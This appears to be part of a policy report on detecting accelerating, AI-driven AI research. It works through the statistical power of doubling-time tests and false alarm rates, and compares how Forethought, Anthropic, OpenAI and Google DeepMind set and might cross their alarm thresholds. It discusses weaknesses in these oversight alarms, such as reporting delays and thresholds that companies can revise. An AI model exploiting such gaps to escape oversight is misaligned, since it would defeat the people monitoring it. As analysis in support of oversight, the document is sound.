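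## How early feedback could be detected, and the alarms companies have set

Public data will probably reveal self-sustaining feedback later than company records could, because economic effects arrive late and companies keep their best algorithms secret. But even an analyst with full access to those records would have to wait for several doublings of software efficiency to distinguish shrinking doubling times from random variation.

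### How long detection takes

In the earlier example with *r* = 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes 0.89 times as long as the last. Suppose an analyst measures each doubling time with a random error of about 20% and fits a straight line to the logarithms. The true slope is ln 0.89, or about −0.12 per doubling. After *n* doublings, the uncertainty in the fitted slope is

standard error = noise / √(*n* × (*n*² − 1) / 12)

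A one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate has 80% power when the true slope is about 2.5 standard errors below zero. Power is 78% with six doublings and 92% with seven. If the analyst also has to estimate the noise from the same few measurements, power with seven doublings falls to about 83%.

If the first doubling takes six months, the sixth arrives after 27.5 months, when software is 64 times as efficient as at the start, and the seventh after 30.5 months, when it is 128 times as efficient. The table shows what is needed to reach about 80% power at other noise levels and starting paces.

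| Noise in each doubling time | Doublings needed | Gain in software efficiency | Months if the first doubling takes 12 months | Months if it takes 6 months | Months if it takes 0.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 16 times | 41 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 6 or 7 | 64 or 128 times | 55 or 61 | 27.5 or 30.5 | 2.7 or 3.0 |
| 30% | 8 | 256 times | 66 | 33 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 10 | 1,024 times | 75 | 38 | 3.8 |

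A faster start shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of doublings needed. The last column could apply to a company that had automated all its research and worked ten times as fast. Its analyst would get an answer in about three months, but in this model software efficiency would become infinite after five and a half months.

Stronger feedback is easier to detect. With *r* = 1.5 and 20% noise, four doublings are enough, and they take 17.5 months. With *r* = 1.1, the analyst needs about ten doublings, which take almost four years.

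The assumption of 20% noise is optimistic. The Epoch AI researcher's 80% interval for software progress, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, corresponds to doubling times from a year down to about two months. Some of that error would affect every measurement equally and leave the slope unchanged. But the calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If a new training method shortened several doublings in a row, the test could raise an alarm even if there were no feedback.

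### What an alarm is worth

As in the earlier example of 100 technologies, the probability that an alarm is correct depends partly on how likely feedback was beforehand. If that chance was 20% and the test detects real feedback 60% of the time, 75% of its alarms are correct when the false alarm rate is 5%, but only 33% are when the rate is 30%.

| Chance of feedback before the test | Alarms that are right, 5% false alarm rate | 10% rate | 30% rate |
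|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 24% | 10% |
| 20% | 75% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 92% | 86% | 67% |

A rate of 30% is realistic. The rule Ho and colleagues tried on AI benchmarks averaged 38%, and some of the bubble tests did worse.

Even at a 5% false alarm rate, the test misses four in ten cases of feedback, so the absence of an alarm only lowers the chance of feedback from 20% to about 10%.

Testing many series raises the false alarm rate, just as repeating a test does. With four measures of progress at each of five companies, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent and each has a 5% false alarm rate. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, 20, which gives each test a rate of 0.25%. In the example with 20% noise, the analyst then needs eight doublings instead of seven. This adds less than three months, but software efficiency doubles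 again in that time.

Choosing a series because it has risen has the same effect and is harder to notice. If an analyst looks at charts of ten unrelated series and tests only the one that bends upwards most, the false alarm rate is about 40%, even though the analyst ran only one test. People who study Anthropic because its index sped up in 2026 have this problem. The best remedy is to treat the rise as a hypothesis, fix the measure, dates and threshold in advance, and test it on later scores, which means waiting for more doublings.

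### Missed alarms and false ones

Whether a company should act on a doubtful alarm depends on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the chance that feedback is real, acting has the lower expected cost when

*p* × cost of missing feedback > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

If an alarm has a 75% chance of being right, a company should act on it unless a false alarm would do more than three times as much harm as missing real feedback. If the chance is 33%, the company should act only if missing feedback would do at least twice as much harm as a false alarm. If missing feedback would do more than about ten times as much harm, the company should act without waiting for an alarm, because a 10% chance of feedback is already enough to justify acting.

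Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) argues that if feedback accelerated AI research unnoticed, it could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone had prepared for them, or give one company's leaders illegitimate power. The acceleration would also make rivalry between companies harder to manage. A company can now judge a competitor's likely pace from its stock of chips, but fast software progress would make that estimate unreliable.

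A false alarm is harmful if it leads to a long pause. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Repeated false alarms would also make people less willing to respond to a real one.

Less burdensome responses can have lower thresholds. Extra measurements or access for outside evaluators might be worthwhile at a 10% chance of feedback, while a long pause might need much stronger evidence. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger lighter precautions. Forethought proposes a temporary pause while a company investigates whether AI caused a speed-up and whether it will last.

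### Proposed indicators

Forethought considers AI dangerous once it can triple the pace of a company's software progress from its 2020–23 level. It proposes two warning signs:

- **Measured progress.** The company makes three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months, and AI is a plausible cause. The long period makes a lucky streak less likely to set off the alarm. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth in six months is enough.
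- **Research tasks.** AI can do so many research tasks alone that it might soon triple the pace. This sign is meant for sudden jumps, which progress measurements would show too late. A company might choose ten tasks such that a model unable to do five of them could not greatly speed up research.

Forethought asks companies to measure progress every two months and to pause if either sign appears, unless they have strong protections. These include security that can keep out state hackers and approval of major decisions by an outside organisation. If a model passes the task test but staff doubt that the result matters, they can run a trial with a few colleagues using the model. Companies would need to replace the tasks regularly. OpenAI's agents already complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, close to the 50% in Forethought's example, though the tasks differ.

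*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen measures and assigns them to different organisations. Companies would run task tests and surveys, and record how researchers spend their time. Governments would collect sensitive figures confidentially, possibly publishing only industry totals. Independent researchers would estimate headcounts and the use of computing power from public sources, and build tools for tracking researchers' time.

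One of these measures is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than people. It should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it also rises when a company buys more chips for experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend combining measures. If capital's share rose while researchers spent much less time coding and the computing used for experiments stayed the same, automation would be a more convincing explanation.

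A January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong proposed checking whether progress keeps accelerating once the supply of chips is constrained. This comes closest to testing for self-sustaining acceleration, because it removes the main competing cause, growth in the number of chips. But companies are still adding chips quickly, and a company that ran short could move chips from serving customers to research. An analyst would therefore need to know how much computing power the company used for research, as well as how much it owned.

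| Indicator | Claim it tests | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress compared with an earlier period | Progress has sped up | Companies, with outsiders limited to released models |
| AI's success on research tasks | AI could speed up research | Companies and outside evaluators |
| Trials, staff surveys and researchers' use of time | AI is speeding up researchers | Companies |
| Headcount, capital's share and uses of computing power | Something other than AI caused the speed-up | Companies, with rough outside estimates |
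| Acceleration while chips are scarce | Feedback sustains itself | Companies, with rough outside estimates of total chips |

Companies hold most of this data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It found that outsiders depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, and that new transparency laws did not focus on research automation. Research could therefore accelerate greatly inside a company with few visible effects.

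They also warn that better data may not settle the dispute. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid automation or an early plateau, and the two groups assumed different things about how AI research works. For example, someone who expects a few hard tasks to hold everything back could still expect a fast year while AI takes over the easy ones, so such a year would not change that person's mind, though it might look decisive to someone else. Each side would have to say beforehand what result would count against its view, such as progress not having slowed by a certain date.

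### Anthropic's threshold

Of the companies' published alarms, Anthropic's has come closest to going off. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets a threshold for automated AI research that its models can cross in either of two ways. They could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

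- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the rate it would otherwise expect.
- That pace is also twice the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, chips or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

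Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency must improve 27-fold. That is three times its usual rate of progress, as in Cotra's calculation.

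Forethought calls tripled software progress dangerous, while Anthropic treats it as an early warning. Forethought's own measured-progress warning goes off when software progress doubles, which in Anthropic's example raises overall progress only 1.5-fold.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company as saying that the threshold "functions as a potential early warning". The company is concerned about growth by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion in a year, counting computing power and algorithms together. On a logarithmic scale, that is 3.1 to 10.5 times the old pace of ninefold growth a year. The alarm, set at twice the old pace, is therefore not far below the bottom of the range.

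Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The original policy committed the company to pause if it could not have adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Its plans for this threshold include ambitious security projects, detailed logs of AI development, and tests of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model.

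### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

In August, Anthropic said that its models had not crossed the threshold. An article carried by Webull reports that the company had become less confident of this because models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete task tests. Models still had room to improve on one test, in which they try to find the causes of problems from Anthropic's own work that its staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, the best internal model scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. This gap is fairly good evidence that models could not yet replace the staff, but it is little help in judging whether progress had doubled.

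The private version of the August report was less definite about the pace of progress than the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its central estimate of just below two was more likely to be too high than too low, but did not rule out a higher figure. METR judged that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of those models causing a catastrophe was low.

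Cotra goes further and reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She notes that the company said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, so if the company were confident that it would soon reach twice the old pace, it would arguably have met that part already. However, Anthropic wrote only that it may meet the threshold, not that it expects to.

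Cotra's reading has strong support on the cause of the acceleration, because the policy requires only that AI be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The size of the acceleration is less certain. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution around its estimate of 1.9, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is about 40%. This calculation ignores the choice of models and assumptions, which can change the estimate considerably.

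The choice of baseline could also change the result. METR compared the past year with Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest extended pace before AI helped much. If three generations of models within that period improved unusually fast, the ratio of the past year's pace to the baseline would be lower. The ratio might be lower still if the company also counted other developers' progress.

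Anthropic has plausibly crossed the threshold, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it has. A 40% chance would justify acting as if it had, if missing a real crossing would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. That condition seems easy to meet for measures such as better logs and outside review, which Anthropic already plans or has tried.

The company makes this decision itself. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, approve its risk reports and judge whether its risk assessment is adequate. According to Brinsa, McCandlish wrote after METR's study that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain how to combine them.

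Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if the company itself has concluded that a model crossed the threshold and if the company's public report leaves out information needed to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can request a review earlier, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not for the August report. METR's study went ahead because Anthropic chose to allow it.

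Anthropic can also change its rules. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. The current policy took effect a week before the date the report covers. Mowshowitz finds the new wording acceptable but expects companies to revise a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

Reporting adds further delay. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. Its August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after that cutoff. The policy also requires an extra analysis within 30 days once Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Without that analysis, a company in the fast case above, where the first doubling takes 0.6 months, could go from that doubling to the limit of the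 model between two reports.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying a High model and while developing a Critical one.

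A fivefold speed-up that lasts for months is much less likely to be a false alarm than a doubling, but the alarm comes much later. The superhuman-scientist criterion could be met earlier, but a May 2026 critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI has not defined it clearly. It also notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement, and it calls for independent evaluators to decide when a model has crossed the line.

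These levels may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave a model the Critical label for the first time, for its hacking ability rather than for self-improvement.

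The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI. It does not define a substantial acceleration numerically, which leaves more room for judgement than Anthropic's factor of two or OpenAI's factor of five.

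The example with *r* = 1.2 shows how far apart these alarms are. The table assumes that software efficiency used to double every six months, that the stock of chips is fixed and that measurements are perfect.

| Event | Months after the start | Gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| One year's progress in 6 months (Forethought, if AI is very likely the cause) | 32 | 180 times |
| Two years' progress in 12 months (Anthropic) | 35 | 380 times |
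| Three years' progress in 18 months (Forethought) | 37 | 810 times |
| Current pace reaches three times the old one (Forethought's danger level) | 38 | 1,000 times |
| Current pace reaches five times the old one (OpenAI's Critical level, before the months of confirmation) | 45 | 22,000 times |
| Software efficiency becomes infinite | 55 | no limit |

Forethought's 18-month alarm goes off only about three weeks before the pace triples, because the average still includes the slower early months. The six-month version gives almost six months' warning, but a lucky streak is more likely to set it off. A company that used the 18-month version and measured progress every two months could see the alarm only after the pace had tripled.
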